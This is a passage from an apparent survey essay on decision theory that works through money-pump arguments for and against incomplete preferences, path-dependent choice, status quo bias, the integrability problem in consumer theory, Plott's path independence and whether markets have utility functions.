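- The irrationality of single sourings: if an agent knows what choices she faces, then giving up X and later choosing X− is an irrational sequence.
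- Rational decomposition: if a sequence of choices is irrational and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
- Decision-tree separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
- Future-choice independence: whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later.

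Suppose the traveller's beliefs and preferences are rational, and she exchanges A for B and then B for A−. The sequence is irrational, so by rational decomposition at least one of the exchanges must be irrational. By separability, it cannot be the second, because by then she could reach only B and A−, and she has no preference between them. The first exchange must therefore be irrational. By future-choice independence, this does not depend on whether she makes the second exchange, so the first would be irrational even if she kept B.

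Gustafsson supports this by appealing to regret. If the traveller ends up with A−, she has reason to regret the first exchange, in which she gave up A. She has no reason to regret the second, because she does not prefer the diving trip she turned down to A−.

He also offers a broader principle, precautionary backward induction. It forbids choosing one option over another if the first could lead to an outcome worse than one the second could lead to, but not the reverse. Only outcomes that can be reached without irrational later choices count. In the travel agent's first set of offers, accepting B could lead to A−, which is worse than keeping A, and could not lead to anything better than A, so she should refuse.

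In the mirror case, the broader principle implies the opposite of Bewley's rule. If she would be free to choose either option at the second exchange, she should accept B, because doing so could lead to A+, which is better than A, and could not lead to anything worse than A.

### A forcing pump against gaps

Precaution protects the traveller from the first set of offers but makes her vulnerable to a more elaborate one. The new pump needs a gap that survives some souring of each option. On Gustafsson's definition, every gap survives some souring. He assumes that a gap that survives a souring of one option also survives some souring of the other, because whatever makes two options hard to compare should affect both alike. One possible counterexample is a person who can't compare existing with never having existed, since there may be no worse version of never having existed. Gustafsson excludes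 such cases by considering only outcomes that could follow from some decision the agent might face.

Let A−− be the safari with no spending money and a $50 fee, and let B− be the diving trip with a $50 fee. Suppose the traveller doesn't rank either version of the diving trip against any version of the safari. She starts with A and faces up to four offers, and the first one she accepts is final.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she would do |
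|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− | she hears offer 2 | accept |
| 2 | A−− | she hears offer 3 | either |
| 3 | B | she hears offer 4 | accept |
| 4 | B− | she keeps A | either |

At the fourth offer, she may take B− or keep A, since she prefers neither to the other. Refusing the third offer would therefore mean giving up B for a choice between B− and A, and she does not prefer A to B−, so the precautionary principle requires her to accept B. At the second offer, she effectively chooses between A−− and B, and may take either. Refusing the first offer would therefore mean giving up A− for a choice between A−− and B, and she does not prefer B to A−−, so the principle also requires her to accept A−. She loses $50, although she could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

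Unlike the dean's reordered offers, this series has a point where backward induction permits her to go on, namely the refusal of offer 2. Gustafsson therefore gives a separate three-step proof that she need not trust her judgement after a mistake.

- Suppose she could reach offer 4 without making an irrational choice. Then she might take B− there, so precaution makes refusing offer 3 irrational. Since she has to refuse offer 3 to reach offer 4, this is a contradiction.
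- Suppose she could reach offer 3 without making an irrational choice. Refusing it must be irrational, by the first step, so she would take B. She might then take A−− or refuse it at offer 2, and precaution makes refusing offer 1 irrational. That is another contradiction.
- Suppose she could reach offer 2 without making an irrational choice. Refusing it must be irrational, by the second step, so she would take A−−. Refusing offer 1 would then amount to choosing A−− over A−, which is irrational.

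So refusing offer 1 is irrational. To conclude that her preferences are irrational too, Gustafsson adds that rational preferences should not force an otherwise rational agent into such a loss in any possible situation. The argument doesn't assume that preferences are transitive or satisfy independence, so he can use it to establish completeness before he argues for the other axioms.

Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two things if one were to compare them, so completeness does not require anyone to have already formed an opinion about every possible pair of options. Similarly, a calculator can find the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum. This account makes completeness less demanding, but it does not help someone who has compared a safari with a diving trip at length and still ranks neither above the other.

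### Objections to the precautionary principle

The principle forbids the traveller to exchange the safari for the diving trip, even if she is certain that she would keep the diving trip. That is hard to accept, because she can avoid the danger entirely by refusing the soured safari later.

It also conflicts with a natural way of treating uncertainty about one's own choices. Suppose that at offer 3 the traveller thinks refusing would give her a 99% chance of keeping A and a 1% chance of taking B−. Under expected multi-utility, she must accept B only if every one of her utility functions ranks B above this gamble. The functions that favour the diving trip do, but a function that values A well above B ranks the gamble higher. So she has no preference between B and the gamble, and may refuse. If she were indifferent between A and B, a 1% risk of a dearer diving trip would be a good reason to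 choose B, because any disadvantage breaks a tie, but it need not settle the choice if she does not rank A and B at all, even as equal.

In response to the case of certainty, Gustafsson replies that his derivation assumes nothing about what the agent expects. The same reply applies to the gamble, so anyone who rejects the precautionary principle has to reject one of the four premises from which it is derived.

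Gustafsson credits Rabinowicz with a possible counterexample to rational decomposition. Suppose the traveller is undecided between two complete rankings, one with the diving trip at the top and the other with it at the bottom. The first ranking supports exchanging A for B, and the second supports exchanging B for A−. But both rankings put A above A−, so both count against the sequence as a whole.

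Gustafsson objects that the first exchange can be defended only if the traveller ignores the second. The example can avoid this by having her falsely believe that she would keep the diving trip. He then objects that a rule against only the whole sequence never requires her to act differently at any particular moment. It is reasonable to expect advice to do that, but the objection shows only that a theory that rules out sequences alone is little help to someone halfway through one. It does not show that every bad sequence contains a bad step.

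Future-choice independence is also open to dispute, and Gustafsson used to deny it. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016), he held that the traveller may exchange A for B if she then keeps B. If she goes on to exchange B for A−, that second exchange is not itself irrational, but it makes the first one irrational. He gave up this view because it makes the rationality of what she does now depend on events that have not happened yet.

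That leaves separability, which Thornley rejects.

### Thornley's policy

Thornley suggests that an agent with gaps adopt a policy of never choosing an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. In the travel agent's first set of offers, the traveller may keep A or exchange it for B. If she exchanges it, she has turned down A, so she will not take A−. She ends up with A or B and does not lose the $50.

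Policies that protect people from temptation usually require them to act against their preferences at some point. Someone who resolves to have only one drink has to refuse the second when she wants it. Thornley proves that his policy never requires this, given three assumptions:

- The agent's strict preferences are transitive.
- The agent knows in advance what it will be offered.
- The agent can use backward induction.

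An agent that can keep A or move on to a choice between B and C will keep A if it strictly prefers A to both, because it foresees that moving on would leave it with something it likes less. So if it moves on, it does not strictly prefer A to both.

Suppose the policy required the agent to act against a preference. It would have to forbid B, because the agent prefers A to B, and leave the agent with C, although the agent prefers B to C. By transitivity, the agent would then prefer A to both B and C, which we have just ruled out. Thornley notes that the proof extends easily to problems with more outcomes. In general, if the policy forbids an option, it also forbids everything the agent likes less than that option.

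Each assumption matters. Without foresight, the traveller might give up A for the diving trip, learn that the operator has cancelled it, and find that the only holiday left is A−, which the policy forbids her to take. Thornley thinks such losses reflect ignorance and not a fault in her preferences.

Without transitivity, the proof can fail even if the agent knows everything. Suppose the agent prefers A to B and B to C but does not rank A against C. It may pass up A and move on to the choice between B and C, since C is not worse than A. The policy then forbids B, so the agent has to take C, although it prefers B. Defenders of gaps can't simply use the usual money-pump argument for transitivity to rule out this case, because Gustafsson argues that this argument fails if rational preferences may be incomplete.

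In the forcing pump, the policy stops the traveller from taking A−− once she has refused A−, and from taking B− once she has refused B. So if she refuses the first offer, she will end up with A or B. But she has not turned anything down when she hears that offer, so if she expects to take B later, she may see it as a choice between A− and B, which she does not rank. She could then take A− without breaking the policy as worded. To prevent this, we have to count her as turning down A when she gives it up.

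The mirror case needs a similar extension. If the traveller keeps A, she passes up A+ before anyone has offered it to her, so a policy that looks only at past refusals does not stop her. She needs to compare every outcome she could reach from the start.

### Petersen's dynamic strong maximality

Petersen gives a rule of this kind, dynamic strong maximality, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The paper is partly a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, who had argued that gaps in preferences lead agents to follow dominated strategies. The rule applies to whole plans instead of single choices. At each point the agent does two things.

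- It finds the plans it can still carry out and keeps those that strong maximality permits. If its preferences are transitive, these are the plans to which it strictly prefers no other available plan.
- Among these, it excludes any plan that was already worse than another plan when it had both available.

It may then follow any remaining plan. The second step only narrows down plans that are already acceptable, so the rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences.

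With the first set of offers, the traveller starts with plans that lead to A, B and A−. She excludes A− because she prefers A. If she exchanges A for B, both B and A− pass the first step at the next offer, but she keeps B because A− was worse than A, which was available earlier. In the mirror case, she excludes keeping A because A+ is better, so she accepts the diving trip and may then keep it or exchange it for A+. In the forcing pump, she excludes A−, A−− and B− at the start and ends up with A or B.

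The rule also handles the intransitive agent that was a problem for Thornley's policy. That agent prefers A to B and B to C, so when it considers all three plans together, only A is permissible, and it never reaches the choice between B and C. Petersen's results require only Suzumura's condition, not transitivity.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences can never require it to accept a sure loss. He calls it opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences allow it to do otherwise. An agent that is both is invulnerable. Whether an agent has these properties depends on how it plans.

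| Way of planning | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | strong maximality | unexploitable when chance plays no part |
| Naive | dynamic strong maximality | opportunistic, but with a restriction when chance plays a part |
| Sophisticated | strong maximality | not always opportunistic |
| Sophisticated | dynamic strong maximality | opportunistic, with or without chance |
| Resolute | strong maximality, applied once at the start | opportunistic, because it never abandons its plan |

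The myopic result is consistent with Gustafsson's forcing pump because the two use different ideas of compulsion. Petersen's agent is compelled only when it strictly prefers what it is about to take. A myopic traveller would refuse A− at the first offer because she holds A and prefers it. The traveller in Gustafsson's pump is compelled by the precautionary principle, which Petersen's agents do not follow.

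For naive choosers, Petersen proves that a plan the agent finds acceptable now stays acceptable as the agent carries it out, and that any plan the agent later finds acceptable is one it would have approved at the start. Naive choosers usually get into trouble by changing their minds, and this result rules out the harmful changes. When chance plays a part, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. That condition fails if, for example, somebody predicts the agent's choice and uses the prediction to decide what to offer.

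Sophisticated choosers face a different problem, because backward induction requires a prediction for every later choice and a gap does not supply one. Petersen uses a procedure that Rabinowicz proposed in 1995. The agent splits the problem into several versions, one for each choice it might make at the later point, then solves each version and compares the solutions. In the version where the traveller later keeps B, she may choose A or B. In the version where she later takes A−, she chooses A, since moving on would lead to A−. After comparing the solutions, she settles on A or B.

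That works here, but the procedure compares options locally and does not always prevent a loss when used with strong maximality alone. It always prevents one when used with dynamic strong maximality, even in the cases involving predictors.

These results show that gaps need not lead to dominated strategies. They do not settle whether an agent that follows such a rule will gradually come to behave as if it had no gaps. They also depend on letting earlier options influence later choices, which separability forbids.

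### Should past options matter?

Thornley's policy makes choices depend on the past. Two travellers with the same preferences each hold a diving ticket and are offered A− in exchange for it. The traveller who gave up A for her ticket must refuse, but the one who won hers in a raffle may accept.

Gustafsson regards this as honouring a sunk cost. The safari with the money is equally out of reach for both travellers, so it should not influence either of them. He considers a possible defence: the first traveller might reason that her earlier choice must have been rational, and that it would not have been if it led to A−, so she must keep the diving trip. He replies that she has no reason to care now whether her earlier choice was rational.

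The comparison with sunk costs is less damaging than it sounds. People who honour sunk costs usually do something they would rather not do, such as sitting through a dull film because they have paid for the ticket. The traveller who refuses A− does not prefer it to the holiday she keeps. Her preferences leave the choice open, and she settles it by looking at what she gave up. She no more acts against her preferences than if she had tossed a coin.

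*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that Gustafsson's arguments work only against agents that can't remember their earlier choices. This is too strong, because an agent can remember everything and still think that options it can no longer reach have no bearing on what to do. But memory makes the policy easy to follow, since the traveller only has to remember what she turned down.

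The economist Mark Machina defended letting past choices count, on the grounds that what somebody has already done can change how much she values her remaining options. Gustafsson agrees that, for example, a person who had fish for lunch may want something else for dinner. But he replies that this doesn't show that an option's value depends on what she could have chosen earlier but did not, and Thornley's policy relies on such unchosen options. The reply works against someone who says that the diving trip has become more valuable. Thornley doesn't have to say that, because his policy leaves the traveller's preferences unchanged and affects only how she chooses between options they don't rank.

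Gustafsson treats sticking to a tie-breaking rule as a form of resolute choice, in which an agent adopts a plan and carries it out regardless of what it would choose afresh. Resolute choice is much harder to defend for an agent with cyclic preferences. The new member of staff could escape the dean's reordered offers by resolving to keep A, but she would then have to refuse C at the last offer, when she prefers C to A and is free to take it. The traveller never has to refuse a preferred option in this way.

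To block Gustafsson's argument at this point, a defender of gaps has to say that having turned down A makes it irrational for the traveller to take A−. Showing that she may follow the policy isn't enough, because the derivation needs only the claim that taking A− at the second exchange would not be irrational. If rationality allows her to follow the policy but does not require it, that claim is true, and the other premises still imply that the first exchange was irrational.

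Rabinowicz agrees that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser, but he argues that rationality does not require resoluteness, because it applies to individual actions and not to whole courses of action. Someone who shares this view can still resist Gustafsson by rejecting rational decomposition. They can say that the traveller who ends up with A− has done badly overall without making an irrational choice at any point. That seems at least as plausible as calling her irrational for taking a diving trip she fully intended to keep.

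The case for completeness may also depend on what the agent wants. Thoma (2017) argues in *Advice for the Steady* that the core requirements of standard decision theory have an instrumental justification only for agents who want their choice dispositions to be stable over time and across contexts. A traveller would have a reason to fill in her ranking if she wanted to treat B and A− the same way whatever she had turned down, but not if she was happy to let her choice depend on the past.

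An agent that remembers what it gave up and plans accordingly will keep its money even if Gustafsson is right that its preferences are irrational.

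## Choices that depend on the path taken

Under Thornley's policy, what a traveller with a diving ticket may do next depends on whether she gave up a better safari for it or won it in a raffle. Writers call this path dependence, but they also use the term for several other patterns of choice. For each pattern, we can ask whether one utility function could still describe the agent's choices among visible options. A visible option is what an observer can see, such as a city or a bundle of goods, and doesn't include the agent's history.

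| What the choice depends on | Example | When it rules out a utility function over the visible options |
|---|---|---|
| what the agent holds | a traveller keeps whichever ticket she has | when she would keep either ticket even if we sweetened the other |
| how the agent arrived | a traveller prefers New York to Boston only if she came from Washington | when a strict preference reverses |
| the order of small trades | an agent trades at rates it considers fair and ends up poorer | always |
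| how somebody divides the menu | an employer's shortlisting method changes who is acceptable | always |

### What the agent already holds

In a 1989 experiment by the economist Jack Knetsch, about half of the participants who chose between two goods took the first one. When he gave other participants the first good and let them exchange it for the second, about 90% kept it. Economists call this tendency to keep what one already has status quo bias. Indifference could explain some of it, because someone who values two goods equally has no reason to exchange them.

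*A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (Masatlioglu and Ok, 2013) describes an agent with a stronger attachment to what it has. The agent scores every option on several criteria, as a traveller might score holidays on excitement and comfort. If it holds nothing, it takes the option with the highest total score. If it holds x, it considers only x and the options that score at least as high as x on every criterion, and takes the one with the highest total.

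| Holiday | Excitement | Comfort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camping | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Safari | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Diving | 3 | 8 | 11 |

Without a ticket, she goes diving. With a camping ticket, she rules out diving because it is less exciting than camping, so she exchanges her ticket for the safari. She then keeps the safari even if somebody offers her the diving trip. No utility function over the three holidays fits these choices, because she accepts only diving in one case and only the safari in another, even though the menu is the same.

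But her exchanges cannot form a cycle. She gives up a ticket only for a holiday that is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so every exchange raises her total. The total is therefore a one-way utility function for her exchanges.

For finitely many options, Masatlioglu and Ok prove that an agent fits this model exactly when its choices meet three conditions.

- The agent satisfies the weak axiom across all menus it faces with the same holding.
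- If the agent would give up x for y, it strictly prefers y to x when it holds neither, and it would choose only y from the same menu if it already held y.
- If the agent would be willing to leave its holding for any alternative on the menu, the holding makes no difference to its choice.

Masatlioglu and Ok themselves question the last condition. Suppose someone with a job in New York has offers from Boston and San Diego and would accept either. Because she already lives in a big city on the East Coast, she may find Boston more attractive than she would if she were unemployed, and the condition rules this out.

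They also study a more general model, in which each holding has its own set of acceptable replacements. This model allows for a person who never gives up anything. Nobody could use a money pump against her, but she would keep her camping ticket even when offered a safari that was better in every way. Avoiding cycles is therefore a low standard for an agent.

*A Theory of Reference-Dependent Behavior* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2007) describes an agent by a "book" of rankings, one for each thing it might hold, and assumes that whatever the agent chooses becomes its next holding. An agent that prefers y when it holds x, and x when it holds y, will swap them forever. In another example, the agent can have up to three times as much of a good as it is used to, and always takes the most it can. Starting with 1 unit, it moves to 3, then 9, then 27. Its choices also depend on what it holds, but it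 never returns to an earlier amount.

### Changing preferences or missing preferences

Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, suggests that a traveller with a safari ticket keeps it when she cannot rank it against the alternative. On this account, her preferences are incomplete but stay the same. Behavioural economists usually explain status quo bias by saying that owning the ticket makes her like safaris more. Mandler objects that this treats one person with two different tickets as two different agents. Many claims about her preferences then become impossible to test, and we can't say whether an exchange made her better off, because her rankings before and after may disagree.

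The sweetening test cannot distinguish between these explanations. If the traveller refuses to exchange a safari for a diving trip plus a dollar, she may have a gap in her preferences, or holding the ticket may have raised the value she places on safaris by more than a dollar.

We may not even be able to tell from her exchanges that she has gaps. Bossert and Suzumura (2007), in *Non-deteriorating Choice Without Full Transitivity*, require only that whatever an agent chooses be at least as good as what it held before, and assume that the agent is never indifferent between two different options. They prove that if some acyclic preference explains the agent's choices, then so does a complete and transitive one. Each exchange reveals one strict preference, and if these form no cycle, we can extend them to a complete and transitive ranking. Refusals don't constrain that ranking, because whatever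 the agent keeps is at least as good as itself. To infer a gap from a refusal, we have to assume that the agent would have accepted anything it strictly preferred.

Masatlioglu and Ok's traveller is an awkward case for Mandler's explanation. She refuses to exchange the safari for diving, which looks like a gap in her preferences, but chooses diving when she has no ticket. Mandler could reply that the total is a completion she uses only when she has no ticket to keep.

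In *Economics without Preferences* (2025), Mandler also argues that people who cannot rank their options would endanger their own goals by choosing arbitrarily, and that keeping the status quo is the most obvious protection. In the travel agent example, this habit protects the traveller from losses but can make her miss gains.

Incomplete preferences probably don't explain all status quo bias. *The Effect of Ambiguity on Status Quo Bias* (Maltz and Romagnoli, 2015) found no evidence of bias when people knew the odds of both options or when both options were ambiguous, but did find it when exactly one option was ambiguous, whether or not it was the one the person already had. Neither Bewley's model of incomplete preferences nor loss aversion, the theory that losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, predicts this pattern.

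### How the agent arrived

John Wentworth imagines someone who prefers New York to Boston if she has just come from Washington, but Boston to New York if she has just come from Philadelphia. A utility function over cities would have to give the higher number to New York in the first case and to Boston in the second.

Wentworth's repair is to split each city into two states according to where she came from.

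| Full state | Utility |
|---|---|
| New York, from Washington | 1 |
| Boston, from Washington | 0 |
| New York, from Philadelphia | 0 |
| Boston, from Philadelphia | 1 |

Whenever an agent's preferences depend on how it reached a state, we split that state according to the path taken, and repeat until the preferences no longer depend on the path. Hidden state is the part of the full state that an observer cannot see. It may be a memory, as with Thornley's travellers, whose diving tickets become "diving after giving up the better safari" and "diving after winning the raffle". It may also be a device that detects when an agent is cycling through the same visible states and stops it, because the device's record changes even when the visible states repeat.

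The numbers in the table rank some pairs that the traveller never has to choose between. They rank arriving in New York from Washington above arriving from Philadelphia, but once she is in New York she cannot change where she came from. She might well wish she had taken the other route, so Wentworth goes too far in concluding that she cannot have a preference between these two states. But no choice of hers could reveal such a wish, so an observer has no reason to rank them. Splitting states can therefore replace a contradiction with an incomplete ranking.

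### A committee that needs unanimous consent

Wentworth uses a committee to describe an agent that stays where it is whenever its ranking has a gap. The committee makes a change only if every member consents, and a member consents to any change that doesn't lower its own utility. For the pizza agent, one member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushroom.

If the committee has plain cheese, it will accept either topping. Once it has pepperoni, it will accept a slice with both toppings but refuse one with only mushroom. If someone offers it pepperoni and then mushroom, it ends up with pepperoni, and if the order is reversed, it ends up with mushroom. A utility function over the slices could predict these results only if it gave the two toppings equal utility, and adding a penny to one of them would break that tie.

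Any partial order over finitely many options has a committee of this kind, and the smallest one has as many members as the ranking's order dimension. The members use the same test as Masatlioglu and Ok's agent, which gives up what it holds only for an option that is at least as good on every criterion. That agent also has a total score for choosing among acceptable changes, but unanimity alone doesn't determine which one the committee should make. If the committee holds cheese and can have either pepperoni or both toppings, its members would consent to pepperoni, even though both toppings would suit one member better and the other just as well. Bossert and Suzumura discuss a stricter standard for groups that rules this out by requiring a choice that is at least as good as the starting point for everyone and leaves no way to help one member without hurting another.

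Wentworth argues that nobody can exploit such a committee. It can't be led round in a circle, because every change it makes either raises the sum of its members' utilities or leaves each member's utility the same. But like the traveller who follows Bewley's rule, it can miss a sure gain that takes two exchanges, because one member may veto the first. The members could avoid this by making a contract that covers both exchanges.

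Wentworth suggests that human behaviour is roughly that of a committee of utility maximisers. The mathematics doesn't show that a person contains such members, so he adds a conjecture about evolution. If a mutation changes one member's preferences, the result is still a committee and still avoids trading in circles. A mutation in some other design could easily introduce a cycle. Evolution could therefore produce many different committees without passing through wasteful designs. This gives some reason to look for such structures in brains, but it is not evidence that they exist, and it assumes that trading in circles harmed our ancestors.

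### Small trades that do not add up

Suppose we know the rates at which a shopper would exchange small amounts of any goods, whatever she already has. The integrability problem is to determine whether some utility function would produce those rates.

In his 1906 textbook, Vilfredo Pareto assumed that a utility function always exists. The mathematician Vito Volterra, in an otherwise favourable review, pointed out that this is true for two goods but not for three or more. Pareto accepted the criticism and within months produced a theory in which the order of consumption matters. Hosoya (2024), in *The Relationship between Consumer Theories with and without Utility Maximization*, notes that Giovanni Antonelli had already stated the missing condition in 1886. According to *A smooth variant of the Afriat-Varian theorem*, Eugen Slutsky proved in 1915 that demand cannot come from a utility function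 unless this condition holds.

With two goods, the shopper's rate of exchange gives a slope at every point on a graph. If the slopes vary smoothly, we can follow them to draw her indifference curves, which never cross, and number these from worst to best. With three goods, the exchanges she considers fair at each point form a small flat tile. The tiles may not join up into surfaces, so she can make a series of fair exchanges and end up with less of one good and the same amounts of the other two.

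For example, let x, y and z be the numbers of games, consoles and coins an agent has. Suppose it always values one more game at y coins and one more console at nothing. It starts with five coins.

| Step | Why the agent considers it fair | Games | Consoles | Coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Takes a free console | consoles are worth nothing to it | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Buys a game for one coin | it has one console, so a game is worth one coin | 1 | 1 | 4 |
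| Gives the console away | consoles are worth nothing to it | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Gives the game away | it has no console, so a game is worth nothing | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The agent has lost a coin without making an exchange it considered unfair. If we pay it 0.1 coins at each of the four steps, it will strictly prefer to take every step and will still lose 0.6 coins. If we then give it 0.6 coins, it will be back where it started after five changes that it regarded as improvements. No utility function can represent these preferences, because its value would have to rise five times and end where it began.

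The agent's mistake is to give up the console for nothing while it has a game that needs one. An agent with the utility function xy + z would value games the same way but would value a console at one coin for each game it owned. It would ask for a coin for the console and end up with the five coins it started with.

Antonelli's condition detects this kind of mistake. Let gₓ, g_y and g_z be the values the agent puts on small amounts of the three goods. The condition is

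gₓ(∂g_y/∂z − ∂g_z/∂y) + g_y(∂g_z/∂x − ∂gₓ/∂z) + g_z(∂gₓ/∂y − ∂g_y/∂x) = 0.

For the agent in the table, the values are (y, 0, 1). The first two terms are zero and the last is 1, so the condition fails everywhere. For the agent with utility xy + z, the values are (y, x, 1). The first two terms are still zero and the last is 1 − 1 = 0, so the condition holds.

In 1946 Jean Ville proposed a rule against closed routes on which every small step is an improvement. Hosoya proves that, if the values don't change too abruptly, an agent satisfies Ville's rule exactly when Antonelli's condition holds almost everywhere. The condition always holds with two goods, but with three or more, an arbitrarily small change in the agent's rates can break it. We can't infer from this how many real shoppers violate it, since someone who kept losing coins might revise her rates.

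Even a shopper whose rates fit a utility function may not maximise it. Suppose she values each of two goods in proportion to how much of it she already has, which fits the utility function ½(x² + y²). Both goods cost 1 and she has 2 to spend. With one unit of each, her rate of exchange matches the prices, so she sees no reason to trade further. But that bundle has a utility of 1, and spending everything on either good would give her 2. Hosoya therefore needs another condition, a version of the weak axiom, to ensure that the bundle at which she stops trading is the best she can afford.

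Together, the two conditions also determine whether a shopper who can see only her current rates will find a stopping point. If her rates satisfy both, any method of making small improvements will settle at that point once she gets close enough. If they violate Ville's rule, some methods will keep returning her to where she started.

Hosoya shows how to construct a complete ranking from an agent's rates, and this ranking is transitive exactly when the rates satisfy Ville's rule. The console agent's rates break that rule, so its ranking is complete but not transitive. A committee couldn't reproduce the agent's trades, because a committee never makes a series of improvements that leads back to where it started.

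Wentworth compares having a utility function to a conservative field in physics, where the energy needed to move a charge between two points does not depend on the route. This condition is stricter than a utility function requires. Suppose a shopper's utility is the number of litres of wine she has times the number of loaves of bread, and we measure the value of everything in litres of wine. She starts with one of each and ends with two of each. If she gets the wine first, the values of her small gains add up to about 2.4 litres. If she gets the bread first, they add up to about 1.7. The totals differ because a loaf is worth more litres of wine to her when she has more wine. She still has a utility function, so no series of trades she is willing to make can leave her worse off than when she started.

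Suda (2007), in *Vilfredo Pareto and the Integrability Problem of Demand Functions*, uses this distinction to defend Pareto. In 1892 Pareto required the totals to be the same along every route, even for two goods. Later economists called this a mistake, because two goods always have an ordinal utility function. Suda replies that Pareto was then treating utility as measurable, and that the stronger requirement is correct in that case. Suda adds that Pareto stated the ordinal case correctly soon afterwards.

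### Dividing the menu

An employer with many applicants might split them into two piles, shortlist the best from each pile and then choose from the shortlist. We would hope that the result doesn't depend on how she splits them. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, made this a formal condition. If C(S) is the set of options an agent may choose from menu S, then for any menus S and T,

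C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

A utility maximiser always satisfies this, because the highest-scoring option overall also has the highest score in its own pile. Agents with gaps in their preferences can satisfy it too. Take the traveller who does not rank a diving trip (B) against a safari, either with $50 (A) or without it (A−). If one pile holds A− and B and the other holds A, all three reach the final round. She then rejects A− and may choose A or B, just as she would from the full menu.

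An agent that chooses maximal options satisfies Plott's condition if its strict preferences are transitive. Acyclic preferences are not enough. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z but does not rank X against Z. When all three are available, it can choose only X. If X and Y are in one pile and Z is in the other, the agent rejects Y in the first round and can then choose Z in the final round.

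Under Plott's condition, shortlisting from only one pile also leaves the final choice unchanged, so C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ T). *Stable and metastable contract networks* (2022) uses this equation as its definition of the condition.

- The agent satisfies Sen's condition alpha. To be acceptable in a large menu, an option must survive shortlisting from any smaller menu that contains it.
- Removing options that the agent would reject anyway doesn't change its choice. If T is part of S and contains all of C(S), then C(S) = C(C(S) ∪ T) = C(T).

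Mark Aizerman and Andrei Malishevski found a simple description of the agents that satisfy Plott's condition. Suppose there are finitely many options and every menu has at least one that the agent finds acceptable. The agent's choices then satisfy the condition if and only if there are several complete rankings without ties such that, on every menu, the acceptable options are exactly those that come top in at least one of the rankings. *Choice and Market Design* (2021) calls this collecting the maximisers.

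One direction is easy to prove. If an option is a ranking's favourite from two piles combined, it is also that ranking's favourite in the pile it came from, so it reaches the final round and is still the favourite there.

For the other direction, we build rankings from the agent's choices. We rank first an option the agent may choose from the full set, remove it, rank second an option the agent may choose from the rest, and so on. The highest-ranked option on any menu was ranked before anything else on that menu was removed, so the agent could choose it from a set containing the whole menu. By alpha, the agent may also choose it from the menu itself.

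We also need to show that every acceptable option in a menu is placed first by at least one ranking. Suppose the agent may choose x from menu A. We start with the full set and keep removing acceptable options that are not in A. Once every acceptable option is in A, the second consequence above implies that the agent may choose exactly the same options from the remaining set as from A. These include x, so we can put x next in the ranking, ahead of everything else in A.

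Pooling the favourites of these rankings is different from requiring unanimous consent, as Wentworth's committee does of its members. Danilov and Koshevoy's *Mathematics of Plott choice functions* gives the example of an agent that may choose either the best or the worst option according to some ranking. Suppose it will buy either the cheapest or the most expensive bottle of wine on the menu. It accepts either bottle from any pair, but never the middle one out of three. This satisfies Plott's condition, because the acceptable bottles are the favourites of two rankings, one by price and the other its reverse. A committee whose members held these two rankings would never agree to replace the middle bottle with either of the others, so the middle bottle would be a maximal option. Pooling favourites gives exactly the maximal options of a partial order if we include all of the order's completions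 without ties.

The wine buyer satisfies Plott's condition but has no utility function over the bottles, so the condition does not guarantee one. It does guarantee one if the agent accepts exactly one option from every menu, since Plott proved that the choices then come from a single complete ranking. But a person with gaps in her preferences may pick differently depending on how we present the menu, even if the set of options she finds acceptable stays the same. If she goes through a list and keeps each option until she finds one she strictly prefers, she will choose diving from a list that begins with diving, and the safari with $50 from a list that begins with the safari without the money.

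### Do markets have utility functions?

Wentworth's main example of hidden state is a market. He argues that markets are very hard to exploit but generally have no utility function, because the distribution of wealth among traders affects what the market does. Economists ask a similar question when they look for a representative agent, a single imaginary shopper whose purchases would match everyone's combined purchases.

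We can test the claim with two shoppers. Ann spends all her money on wine and Bob spends all of his on bread.

| Occasion | Price of wine | Price of bread | Ann's money | Bob's money | Combined purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 wine, 2 bread |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 wine, 1 bread |

Ann and Bob's combined purchases are the same as those of the inconsistent shopper whose efficiency index was 0.8. They therefore violate the weak axiom, and no utility function that always favours having more can explain them. But Ann and Bob each maximise a utility function, so the index does not mean that they wasted 20% of their money. Their combined purchases conflict only because money has moved from Bob to Ann.

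If Ann and Bob always had equal amounts of money, they would together spend half their money on wine and half on bread at any prices. A single shopper whose utility was the amount of wine times the amount of bread would do the same. If Ann always had a fraction s of the money, the matching utility function would be wine^s × bread^(1 − s). So this market has a utility function for any fixed distribution of wealth, but the function changes when the distribution does, as Wentworth's account predicts.

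A market has a representative agent however people divide the money when everyone would spend an extra dollar in the same way. If Ann and Bob both spent half of every dollar on wine and half on bread, moving money between them would not change how much wine and bread they buy in total. Economists often assume a special case of this, in which everyone spends extra money on the same good.

The best-known general results are negative. In the 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that market demand must meet a few basic requirements but can otherwise respond to prices in almost any way, even if every shopper maximises utility. *What a Difference a Sum (∑) Makes* (Hands, 2012) describes this as the integrability question asked about a whole market. Economists regarded the answer as a success for individual shoppers but a failure for markets.

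These theorems support Wentworth's conclusion but not quite his reason for it. They apply even when everyone's possessions stay fixed, because a rise in the price of bread makes people who own bread richer and so changes the distribution of wealth. So even if there is no path dependence, and the same prices and possessions always lead to the same demand, the market may still have no utility function.

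A market is also only loosely comparable to a unanimous committee. In Wentworth's market, a trade happens only if no member loses by it, but real traders do not need everyone's consent. When a new bakery sells cheap bread to willing customers, the bakery across the road becomes poorer without having agreed to those sales.

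## Whether missing preferences get filled in over time

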